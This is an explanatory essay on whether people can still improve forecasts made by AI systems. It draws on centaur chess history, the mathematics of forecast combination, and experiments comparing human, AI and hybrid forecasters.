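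Human partners can also lose points by trusting the engine too little. In July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky used a 2008 version of Rybka in a match against Stockfish 5, which was rated about 240 points higher. He lost the first two games. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014), he says he followed Rybka's top suggestion "blindly" at move 15 of the first game, and it lost a pawn for nothing. Having lost confidence in the program, he rejected a correct suggestion at move 28. In the second game he overruled it successfully at move 16 and kept the game level for about forty more moves. Then, tired, he quickly played a losing move that the program had only briefly ranked first. Two losses prove little, since Rybka alone would have been expected to score about 20% against Stockfish. But the games show how hard it is, even for a grandmaster, to know when to overrule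 an engine that is usually right.

*Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), a review of Kasparov's book, reports that he expected programs and hardware to improve until the human partner added nothing. After DeepMind's program AlphaZero had produced even stronger play, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) that for now the answer "surely seems to be yes". He thought people might return once several programs were as strong as AlphaZero, to examine the positions where the programs disagreed.

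### Correspondence chess

If people can still help anywhere, it should be in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and think about a move for days or weeks. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a long-time player gives a gloomy account of how the game has changed. When players relied on printed sources, the best of them could win by large margins. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The author won the 1996 North American Invitational with nine more wins than losses, when engines were available but too weak to have much influence. He or she now sees correspondence chess as an early warning for other activities that AI might make irrelevant.

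Stronger play produces more draws, so wide margins become rare. According to The Spectator Australia, fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, and the share is even lower when engines play each other. In the 2014 freestyle tournament, 72.5% of games between two centaurs were draws, compared with 61% of games between centaurs and engines. When almost every game is a draw, a player who contributes insight and one who only copies the engine can finish with nearly the same score.

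### Partners who are too strong to follow

A strong engine can also be a poor teammate. Human players often adopt a move an engine recommends and then don't know how to continue. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) introduces two team versions of chess to study this. In one, each team has a strong and a weak member who can't consult each other, and a coin toss before every move decides which member plays it. In the other, the strong member chooses the type of piece and the weak member chooses the move.

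The usual strong member was Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The weak member was Maia, a program trained to imitate online players at roughly the 20th percentile. Hamade and colleagues then built strong members that took Maia's habits into account. In the coin-toss game, the most successful one looked two moves ahead, one for each side, and considered every combination of who might play them. Its team scored 66% against a team led by Leela, although the same program scored only 14% against Leela at ordinary chess. In the other game, the best strong member's team scored 60%, although that program scored less than 1% at ordinary chess.

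Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In the coin-toss games, the successful partner's own moves lowered it by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its Maia teammate's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, against 4.21 for the Maia that played with Leela. The partner's slightly weaker moves helped its team partly by leaving its teammate with easier positions and partly by luring the opposing Maia into errors.

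Since Maia only imitates people, this doesn't measure how much a real person would gain from an engine that better accommodates its partner. Kleinberg applies the idea more widely in KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)*, a November 2026 interview about AI systems that make decisions people don't understand or leave them with tasks they can't finish. The problem is milder in forecasting at first, because people can use a probability without a follow-up. But when news arrives, someone who doesn't know why the AI forecast was 70% will struggle to judge how far to move it.

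### How far the comparison with forecasting holds

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board, so a person working with an engine can contribute only judgement, not extra facts. A forecaster may know something that the model has not found. Kasparov similarly contrasted chess with poker, where players hide their cards, but he also noted that poker programs were improving. Hidden information helps a human partner contribute only when the person can see some of it and the program can't.

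Chess also has an opponent, and centaurs earned many of their points by steering a predictable engine into openings that it handled badly. That skill has no counterpart in forecasting an election or an inflation rate, so the 2014 results probably overstate what the same kind of partnership would add to a forecast.

Learning when to trust an AI forecaster takes far longer than learning when to trust a chess engine like Fritz, because feedback is much slower. Stephen could test an opening hundreds of times before the tournament, and a player who doubts an engine's suggestion can let it calculate further or check another engine. A forecaster may wait months for a single outcome, and can't replay an election to see whether the model was overconfident.

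Small differences in skill are hard to detect in both chess and forecasting. A team that wins twice as many games as it loses against its own engine needs about 86 games for its lead to reach two standard errors if 60% of the games are draws, and about 356 if 90% are. Both totals include about 35 games with a winner, because draws give almost no information about which side is better. Questions whose answer is nearly certain have a similar effect in forecasting, since everyone gives them almost the same probability and earns almost the same score. Organisers of engine tournaments reduce the number of draws by starting games from unbalanced positions. Organisers of forecasting contests could likewise choose questions on which the person and the AI are likely to disagree.

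A draw in chess means that neither side had enough extra skill to win, but in forecasting an unlikely event can give the worse forecaster the better score. A tie between chess teams may therefore mean that the person's contribution no longer affects the result. Forecasting teams can tie even when one is better, and the improvement would still help anyone who acts on many forecasts.

Chess suggests that an AI forecaster could be better than every person and still benefit from a human partner. By Kasparov's reckoning, engines were too strong after 2004 for matches against people to be interesting, yet teams that included people won the freestyle finals of 2005 and 2007 and may still have had a small edge in 2014. The decade or so that this lasted in chess is no guide to how long it would last in forecasting, because forecasters can bring in new information and chess players can't.

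Kasparov's point about process also applies to forecasting, but it may not favour people. Much of Cramton and Stephen's work was running several engines, noticing where they disagreed and looking harder at those positions. AI forecasters already combine several models or several runs of one model, and they can be programmed to do more research whenever the answers diverge. A person who joins such a system has to contribute something other than comparing answers.

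## When can a less accurate forecaster improve a more accurate one?

A less accurate forecaster can improve a more accurate one if their errors differ enough. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) worked out how different the errors have to be. They objected to the habit of discarding the worse of two forecasts, because it may contain information that the better one lacks. In one of their airline traffic examples, reproduced in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), two methods had average squared errors of 196 and 188, and a combination of them had 150.

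### The best weight for the human

Suppose every question has a best available probability, which a perfect judge would give using everything anyone could know at the time. A forecaster's error is the stated probability minus the best available one. Let a be the standard deviation of the AI's errors, h the standard deviation of the person's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. Assume that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average.

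If the team gives the person's forecast a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, its average squared error is

w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)rah

The last term comes from the errors that the two forecasters share, which averaging can't remove. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

Best w = (a² − rah) ÷ (a² + h² − 2rah)

The denominator is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The best weight is therefore positive when a² is larger than rah, that is, when r is below a/h.

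If the two are equally accurate, a/h is 1, and the person helps unless the two make identical errors. If the person's errors are 20% larger than the AI's, the correlation between their errors, r, must be below 0.83. In both cases, when the AI is ten points too high, the person must on average be less than ten points too high. Moving the forecast towards the person's then usually moves it in the right direction.

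When r = a/h, the person contributes nothing. This happens, for example, when one forecast is a copy of the other with random noise added (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023, *Too similar to combine?*).

Take an AI whose errors are typically 10 points (a = 0.10), a person whose errors are typically 12 points (h = 0.12), and a correlation of 0.6. Then rah is 0.0072, and

Best w = (0.0100 − 0.0072) ÷ (0.0100 + 0.0144 − 0.0144) = 0.28

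If the AI gives 70% and the person 85%, the team should give about 74%. The team's average squared error from the true probability is 0.0092, against 0.0100 for the AI alone. The Brier score improves by the same 0.0008, because the rest of it comes from chance in the outcomes, which no forecaster can reduce. Detecting this small gain could take about 5,100 questions, by the bound that MacKay's analysis gave for a five-point change.

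The result depends heavily on the correlation. With the same two forecasters:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the person | Squared error at that weight | Squared error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.0059 | 0.0061 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.0076 | 0.0079 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.0100 | 0.0109 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 0.0098 | 0.0115 |

For this reason, a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes. For the same AI, a partner with typical errors of 15 points, uncorrelated with the AI's, would reduce the squared error to 0.0069. A partner as accurate as the AI, but with errors that have a 0.9 correlation with the AI's, would reduce it only to 0.0095.

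### When the AI improves and the person doesn't

If the AI's typical error falls from 10 points to 7, while the person's stays at 12 and the correlation at 0.6, the ratio a/h drops to 0.58, slightly below the correlation. The best weight for the person is then −0.015, or practically zero, so the person's forecast no longer helps.

A team that takes a plain average would have a squared error of 0.0073, much worse than its AI's 0.0049. Even the weight of 0.28, which was ideal for the older AI, would raise the error to 0.0057. *Pooling of Forecasts* (2002) makes the general point that a fixed average can reduce accuracy when one forecast already contains the other's useful information.

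However, the correlation would fall below 0.6 if the AI improved mainly by eliminating mistakes it used to share with people. At 0.3, the best weight for the person would be 0.17, and the team would still beat the improved AI (0.0045 versus 0.0049). Progress in AI therefore doesn't by itself determine whether people can help. According to *Pooling of Forecasts*, a forecast that had become redundant may turn out to be the better one after an abrupt change in the world, which is a reason to keep a record of human forecasts even while they have no weight.

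A negative weight, as in the last row of the table, moves the team's forecast from the AI's forecast away from the person's. If the AI gives 70% and the person 85%, a weight of −0.29 produces about 66%. This can make sense when the two share most of their errors and the person's are larger. Suppose both overreact to the same alarming news, and the person overreacts more. The person's forecast is then further from the truth in the same direction, so the gap between the two forecasts shows which way the AI is wrong.

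Relying on negative weights is risky in practice. Radchenko and colleagues show that they arise when forecasts are highly correlated, and that if the forecasts are also about equally accurate, a tiny error in estimating the correlation can change the weights a lot. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which often works better than using them as estimated, but zero isn't always the best lower limit. With a limit tuned to past data, combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professionals could beat an equal-weighted average by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. Human forecasters may also start to forecast differently if they learn that the team gives their forecasts negative weight.

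### Does disagreement predict the AI's errors?

Nobody knows the best available probability, so a team can't calculate a, h and r directly. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a test that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. Let g be the stronger source's forecast, f the weaker one's and x the outcome. For each question, calculate the disagreement, d = f − g, and the stronger source's error, e = g − x. Then

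Best weight for the weaker source = −average(d × e) ÷ average(d²)

Improvement in Brier score = average(d × e)² ÷ average(d²)

Suppose the weaker source tends to give a lower probability than the stronger one when the stronger one is too high, and a higher probability when it is too low. Then the disagreement d and the stronger source's error e tend to have opposite signs, the average of d × e is negative, and the weaker source gets a positive weight. If the disagreement is unrelated to the stronger source's errors, the best weight for the weaker source is zero, however large the disagreements are. This is Bates and Granger's rule, except that it doesn't require errors to average zero.

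A little algebra turns it into a form that uses only published scores and the gaps between forecasts:

Best human weight = ½ × [1 − (human Brier − AI Brier) ÷ average squared gap]

In the first example, the person's Brier score is worse by 0.0044 and the average squared gap is 0.0100, which again gives 0.28. A person can help as long as their score is worse than the AI's by less than the average squared gap. A plain average helps only if the person's score is worse by less than half the average squared gap.

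For two equally accurate forecasters, a plain average improves the Brier score by a quarter of the average squared gap between their forecasts. Averaging Metaculus's Pros with its best bots could therefore still improve accuracy even though the two are nearly tied, depending on how much they disagree. The gain is 0.0025 if they typically differ by ten percentage points, but only 0.0006 if they differ by five.

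Disagreeing with the model at random can't make a person's forecast useful, because random noise raises the person's Brier score and the average squared gap between the two forecasts by the same amount. If the forecast was already useful, the noise lowers the weight it should get in the combination. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of combinations of language models, similarly defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, not "mere spread among the estimates".

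The formula gives the best weight for past questions, but the best weight for future ones is much harder to estimate. If events have a true chance of 20% or 80%, and the human and model forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the estimated human weight has a standard error of about 0.4 after 100 questions. A team whose true best weight is 0.28 could easily get an estimate of zero or 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,600 questions.

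This helps to explain the forecast combination puzzle, the "repeated finding" that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones (quoted in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*). According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the correlation between forecast errors and weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared error. Later comparisons on many more data series supported this approach.

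That shortcut works well when both forecasters improve the combined forecast. In the first example, it gives the person a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.28, and the squared error hardly changes (0.0094 against 0.0092). But it always gives everyone a positive weight, even a forecaster who no longer helps. With the improved AI, it would give the person a weight of 0.25, and the team would do worse than the AI alone. To find out whether its human member still helps, a team therefore has to estimate how the forecasters' errors are related, even though this is difficult.

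### Weak models that improved strong forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues applied their test to 4,974 resolved yes/no questions that already had a forecast. The forecast was a prediction-market price for 2,941 questions and came from a forecasting crowd for 1,513. For the other 520, which concerned data such as economic statistics and share prices, they averaged forecasts from several standard statistical models. They then asked four open-weight language models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, for their own probabilities. The models received the question, its resolution criteria and the date, but not the existing forecast or any search results.

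On their own, the models were clearly worse than the existing forecasts. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% higher than the existing forecasts' 0.0757 after recalibration. But a pool of the existing forecast and all four models scored 0.0732, which was 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The pool's weights came from questions that had already resolved and could differ between sources.

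The improvement came from four models together, so it doesn't show what a single model would have added. Some of the improvement also depended on negative weights. When Tiwari and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the improvement was 2.47%.

The models helped most on questions where fewer people had contributed to the existing forecast. A simpler version of the pool improved the Brier score by 0.0020 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, but by only 0.0001 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. This pattern is consistent with the idea that a forecast combining many views leaves less for another forecaster to correct, though participation isn't the same as accuracy.

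Letting the weights differ by source accounted for 0.0011 of the total gain of 0.0025. A person might similarly deserve substantial weight on one kind of question and none on another, and a single average over all questions would not show this.

This result calls for caution because the models answered after the events had happened. Their training data ended at least a month before each forecast date, but Tiwari and colleagues can't rule out that some information about outcomes leaked in. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was about as large, at 0.0023, but its interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero. The four models are also much weaker than current AI forecasters, and they had no search tools.

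Most importantly, this experiment tested weak models that assisted stronger sources, most of which were groups of people. We can only infer from it that weak humans can assist a stronger AI. The mathematics is the same in both directions, but human errors may not relate to the AI's in the way it requires. Estimating a human's weight is also harder. A model can answer thousands of old questions in a day, which provides enough data to estimate its weight, while a Pro who answers a hundred questions in a season would need many years to provide as much.

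### Why the person should forecast first

Tiwari and colleagues also repeated the experiment, this time showing the models the existing forecast before they gave their own. The models became more accurate, and their Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979. But what they could add to the existing forecast fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the average gap shrank from 12.6 points to 7.2.

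Smaller gaps alone can't explain the loss. If every model had moved a fixed fraction of the way towards the forecast it saw, giving the models more weight in the pool would have kept the possible gain the same. The models must have moved unevenly, for instance by giving up a larger share of their disagreement on the questions where it was useful. Tiwari and colleagues think the results fit imitation, but they don't claim it was the only cause.

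A person who sees the AI's forecast before settling on their own may move towards it. If they move halfway and the team then averages the two forecasts equally, their original judgement gets a weight of only a quarter. If they move halfway on some questions and all the way on others, no single weight can correct for it. So there is a good case for recording the person's forecast before they see the AI's.

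A person who forecasts alone can't use the AI's research. Teams can mostly avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one before the person reads the AI's case and one after, and keeping both. The formula can then use whichever has worked better in the past. It could also weight the human forecast according to the person's confidence, which matters most for people with specialist knowledge. Experiments with real teams have tested the separate question of whether people improve on an AI forecast after seeing it, which depends on how they behave.

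### When nobody knows how good the AI is

All of this assumes the team has enough past forecasts to estimate the weights. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study the case where it doesn't. In their model, a person has their own forecast and can also use an AI's, but isn't sure how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. They compare the team with the person alone, not with the AI alone.

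If the person knew exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, they could use any new information in them. A person who doesn't know this can look for a rule for combining the two forecasts that beats their own forecast at every level of AI quality they consider possible. Byun and Wilder prove that such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. The rule gives the AI a small weight.

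If the errors may be positively correlated, the condition is stricter:

Largest possible shared error < smallest possible relation between AI and truth × share of the person's variation that is noise

The shared error and the relation to the truth are both covariances. If half of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the shared error has to be less than half of the AI's guaranteed relation to the truth, and if only a tenth is noise, it has to be less than a tenth. A more accurate person can therefore safely gain less from an AI of unknown quality.

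The same difficulty arises when a person assists an AI. Suppose the AI's typical error is either 10 points or 7, but the team doesn't know which. The person's typical error is 12 points, and the correlation is 0.6 as before. A human weight of 0.28 improves the squared error by 0.0008 if the AI's typical error is 10 points, and worsens it by the same amount if it is 7. If both cases are equally likely, the best compromise is a weight of 0.14, which gains 0.0002 on average, about half of what the team could gain if it knew the AI's typical error. If the team insists on doing no harm in either case, it can't give the person any positive weight.

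This uncertainty is hard to avoid, because AI companies release new models every few months and a weight estimated for one may be wrong for the next. Weights may not carry over between subjects either. Byun and Wilder used forecasts that people and a small version of GPT-5 made of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights learned from other topics gave a squared error about six times as large as weights learned on that topic. For experiments on how the framing of an issue affects opinion, the two sets of weights gave almost the same error.

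Across the survey data as a whole, human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.22. Byun and Wilder also tried to reduce the correlation by changing the instructions. Only one of twelve combinations of instruction and data set made it negative. Asking the AI for an "unreasonable" prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters brought the correlation to −0.34 on the survey experiments. The AI's own squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined forecast's error fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049, which is consistent with Bates and Granger's rule.

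### Why reported error correlations can mislead

Byun and Wilder also compared GPT-5 with expert human forecasters on 181 questions from ForecastBench. They reported a correlation of 0.963, which would mean that a weaker partner could hardly help, but their figures look wrong. The human forecasts have a reported squared error of 0.514, while always answering 50% would score 0.25 and superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the benchmark's market questions. The most accurate version of GPT-5, by a wide margin, was the one told to be unreasonable, which scored 0.216 against 0.451 for the ordinary version.

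A coding error would explain all of this, and one obvious possibility is that the outcomes were reversed. A calibrated forecaster who always gives either 20% or 80% should have a Brier score of 0.16, but would get 0.52 if every yes were recorded as a no and every no as a yes. The published figures don't prove that this happened, but they are a good reason to disregard the 0.963. The problem doesn't affect the mathematical results or the survey data.

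Even with correct data, a correlation of this kind would be too high. Byun and Wilder's r in theory describes how far two forecasters' judgements go wrong together, but the error that a researcher can observe on a yes/no question is the probability minus the outcome. This raw error has two parts:

Raw error = (stated probability − best available probability) + (best available probability − outcome)

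The second part is chance, which is the same for everyone who answers the question. If an event with a true chance of 20% happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, even if they share no evidence.

Chance usually makes up the larger part of the raw error. In the first example, the AI and the person had typical errors of 10 and 12 points. Suppose every event has a true chance of 20% or 80%. Their raw errors would then have a correlation of 0.93 if their judgement errors were uncorrelated, and 0.97 if their judgement errors had a correlation of 0.6. These raw correlations are almost the same, but the best human weight is 0.41 with uncorrelated judgement errors and 0.28 with correlated ones.

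*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average raw correlation of 0.77 on 568 Metaculus questions, and concluded that the three work like a single oracle with some noise. Part of that correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects all three models' errors. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so chance contributed at most about that much to each model's score. With that much chance, even models with unrelated judgement errors would have had a raw correlation of about 0.5. Removing it leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the three models' judgement errors, and if chance contributed less, the figure would be closer to 0.77. The models do share many errors, but probably fewer than the raw correlation suggests.

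The test based on disagreement avoids the problem. Both forecasters face the same outcome, so chance cancels when one Brier score is subtracted from the other, and the gap between their forecasts doesn't involve the outcome. Anyone with both forecasters' predictions on a set of resolved questions can therefore estimate the best human weight without first estimating r.

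## Do people working with an AI forecaster beat the AI working alone?

In most experiments so far, people working with an AI have forecast worse than the AI alone, though they usually forecast better than people without one. But this evidence has a large gap, because none of the experiments paired forecasters of proven skill with an AI forecaster as good as today's best.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

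The largest experiment used no language models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether computer models could improve on crowds' forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the competing systems, a website called SAGE. From April to November 2019, 1,085 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made forecasts on 398 questions on subjects such as elections, flu cases and oil prices.

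Each of SAGE's 547 users got one of three versions of the site at random. The first showed historical data. The second added forecasts from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values, and the third also let users adjust the model. Charts and ARIMA forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. A control group of 538 other people used a separate website that had neither charts nor ARIMA forecasts.

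Seeing ARIMA's forecast barely helped the average user. Adjusted for question difficulty, the mean score was 0.039 with the forecast and 0.051 with the data alone, where lower is better. The control group did slightly better than both, at −0.021. The forecast helped only among the better scores. At the 25th percentile, users who saw it scored −0.537, compared with −0.472 for users who saw the data alone and −0.486 for the control group.

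Benjamin and colleagues concluded that access to a model's forecasts helps skilled forecasters but not average ones. The score percentiles are weak evidence for this, because scores were more spread out in the group that saw ARIMA's forecast. A wider spread makes the best scores better and the worst scores worse, regardless of which forecasters earned them.

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence from the same platform, because it measured people's skill on 126 separate questions that had no computer forecasts. The researchers compared the forecasts of users who could see a model with those of users who couldn't, and estimated how much weight users gave the model. On average, people gave their own view 86% of the weight. The better half of the forecasters gave the model about 15%, and the weaker half about 7%.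 The better half also gave the model clearly more weight on questions where it outperformed most people, but the weaker half showed no reliable sign of doing so.

People's reluctance to use the models may not have been a mistake. In simulations, Abeliuk and colleagues found that more trust in a model with a good reputation would have improved forecasts where the model was strong but worsened them where it was weak. The losses would have cancelled out the gains unless people knew when to trust the model.

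The competition's main result concerned combined forecasts. SAGE's best combination had a Brier score of 0.3065 on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, and the best combination for the control group had 0.3398. That is an improvement of about 10%, but very little of it clearly came from computers. SAGE's combination included the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own users, so it drew on twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues worked out where the advantage came from:

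- Applying SAGE's averaging formula to the control group's forecasts produced 31% of it.
- Adding the forecasts of SAGE's users brought the total to 97%.
- Adding the computer's own forecasts to the average supplied the last 3%.

Some of the second step may also be due to the computer, since about two-thirds of SAGE's users could see its forecasts. On questions that suited the models, users who saw the computer's forecasts produced combined forecasts that were 6% better than those of users who didn't. Adding the computer's forecasts to the average gained another 2–3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself. The computer's forecasts helped more when few people had answered a question, so part of their practical value was in letting the same crowd cover more questions.

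Benjamin and colleagues scored the computer alone on 153 questions. Two statistical models beat the average person but did slightly worse than the best combination of forecasts from users who had seen only data. A crowd without computer help therefore beat the computer, and a crowd with help probably did too. The models made a few terrible forecasts, some because of faulty data, and tended to do well on different questions from the crowd. Both facts favor combining the models' forecasts with the crowd's.

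Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the competition's hybrid systems. The claim is plausible and doesn't conflict with SAGE's result, because SAGE was compared with ordinary online workers. If the claim is true, choosing better people improved forecasts more than giving ordinary people a statistical model.

### Assistants built on an early language model

Language models let forecasters discuss a question with the computer instead of just looking at its answer. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, tested whether this helps 991 people recruited through the online research platform Prolific. In November 2023 they answered six questions about the end of the year, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. All the answers were numbers, so accuracy means distance from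 the true value, not a Brier score.

Everyone could chat with an assistant. Two groups had GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month. One group's assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and the other's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

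Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. The assistant designed to give poor advice produced the larger improvement, although the difference between the two was not significant.

One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), largely explains this. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many participants confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The true number was enormous, and the overconfident assistant's users gave much higher answers. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, but the explanation is reasonable.

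The 29% improvement among people given bad advice can't have come simply from copying the assistant's numbers. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked the bad assistant directly how many commercial flights would be in operation on 31 December, its answer was 46% too high. Yet its users had the smallest average error of the three groups on that question. They may have corrected the number or reached a better one by discussing it with the assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues think the discussion itself, with its explicit numbers and uncertainty, made people reason more carefully.

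The bad assistant may have made the group's forecast worse even while it helped individuals. Leaving out the Bitcoin question again, the average person's error was 0.47 with the bad assistant and 0.67 in the control group. But the error of the group's median forecast was 0.28 with the assistant and 0.15 without it. A median can't remove a mistake that many people take from the same assistant. With only five questions, this is only weak evidence. The median forecast of the good assistant's users had an error of 0.11, so sharing an assistant doesn't necessarily make a crowd worse.

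This experiment can't show whether people added anything to the AI. Schoenegger and colleagues reported the assistants' own forecasts only as percentages above or below the correct answers, and did not compare their accuracy with that of the people who used them. The control group also had an assistant, so the effect of having AI help at all is uncertain too. Schoenegger and colleagues warned that any human contribution might be temporary, as Kasparov thought it had been in chess.

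### Managers, investors and Kickstarter projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports an experiment that did score the AI alone. The task was to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much they would eventually raise. The final totals ranged from $10 to $481,926. Nobody could look up the answers, because the projects were still raising money and had started after the models' training data ended.

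The models and the people read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far. About 20 language models each compared every pair of projects in both orders, and each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The 346 managers, recruited on Prolific, each made three comparisons, which Csaszar and colleagues pooled into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, without any technology, while on camera.

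Csaszar and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. The investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19. Given any two projects, Gemini put them in the right order about 79% of the time and the best investor about 67%. (The paper also gives the investor's figure as 60%, but a correlation of 0.45 fits 67% better.)

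To form the hybrids, Csaszar and colleagues put each ranker's scores on a common scale, added the person's scores to the model's, and ranked the projects by the total. No investor saw a model's ranking or its reasons. Gemini and the best investor together scored 0.67, worse than Gemini alone, and no other combination of a person and a model beat Gemini either. Only Gemini paired with another model, GPT-5 Mini, did better, scoring 0.77, though the gain was not significant.

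Adding the scores gives the investor as much influence as the model, which is a lot for someone so much less accurate. A smaller share might have worked better. The published numbers allow a rough check, because the correlation of an equal mix with the outcome should be about

(0.74 + 0.45) ÷ √(2 + 2c)

where c is the correlation between the investor's scores and Gemini's. To produce 0.67, c has to be about 0.58. The best weight for the investor is then only about 5%, and the improvement is too small to show in the second decimal place. An equal mix would have beaten Gemini only if c had been below about 0.29. So the weighting explains why the hybrid was worse than Gemini, but no fixed weighting would have made it noticeably better.

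The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.77 between Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini resembled Gemini more than the investor did, but it was still the better partner because it was almost as accurate as Gemini (0.71).

Two features of the design put the hybrids at a disadvantage. First, they were compared with Gemini, the best of about 20 models on these projects, and some of its lead was probably luck. A fairer test would use a model chosen on earlier projects, since a team has to choose its model beforehand. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with the models on 26 other projects, Gemini remained among the strongest, but the order of the models changed considerably. Second, the shared summaries prevented the investors from using anything they might have found out for themselves.

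The choice of measure matters too. Investors care mostly about finding the few big successes. Compared with the five projects that raised the most, the top five in the managers' pooled ranking raised 85% as much, and the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. The managers' figure was in the range of the better models. By this measure the managers might have been useful partners, but Csaszar and colleagues judged the hybrids by rank correlation. The amounts raised were so uneven that one or two projects could have decided the top-five results.

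Csaszar and colleagues say their findings don't rule out gains when people work with a model during the forecast. They also warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a company makes a more accurate system worse by adding a human check.

### A pilot with prediction-market questions

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which people did work with the models. Of these experiments, it is the most encouraging for human-plus-AI teams but also the least reliable.

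Ming recruited students and local residents in Berkeley, California, by flyer. They worked in 26 teams of three, and each person entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 had one of four language models: two small open ones (Llama 3.1 and Qwen3), GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro. Each team answered 10 yes/no questions, drawn at random from a set of 30 on Polymarket. The models also answered all 30 alone.

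After the forecasts, Ming grouped the people who had used AI by how they used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little thought, "validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning its reasoning and their own. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Score |
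|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who copied the model | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used it to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model scored 3.8, better than the two best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, which both scored 4.6. They also beat the average model, but that lead fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Ming says they "matched or exceeded" the market, but their score was slightly worse than the market's 3.5.

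The sorting makes this result very hard to interpret. Reasoning with the model may have made these people accurate, or people who were already good forecasters may have tended to work that way. Ming's data support the second explanation at least in part. The nine scored higher than the other AI users on tests of reasoning ability, curiosity and intellectual humility, and those traits strongly predicted accuracy among the people without AI. She calls the comparison between styles descriptive, not causal.

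Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't is safer because it doesn't depend on the sorting. The 42 people with AI had an average score of about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 for people without it and much worse than the models' 5.5. Giving these people a model helped them a little on average, but using the model's own answers would have helped far more.

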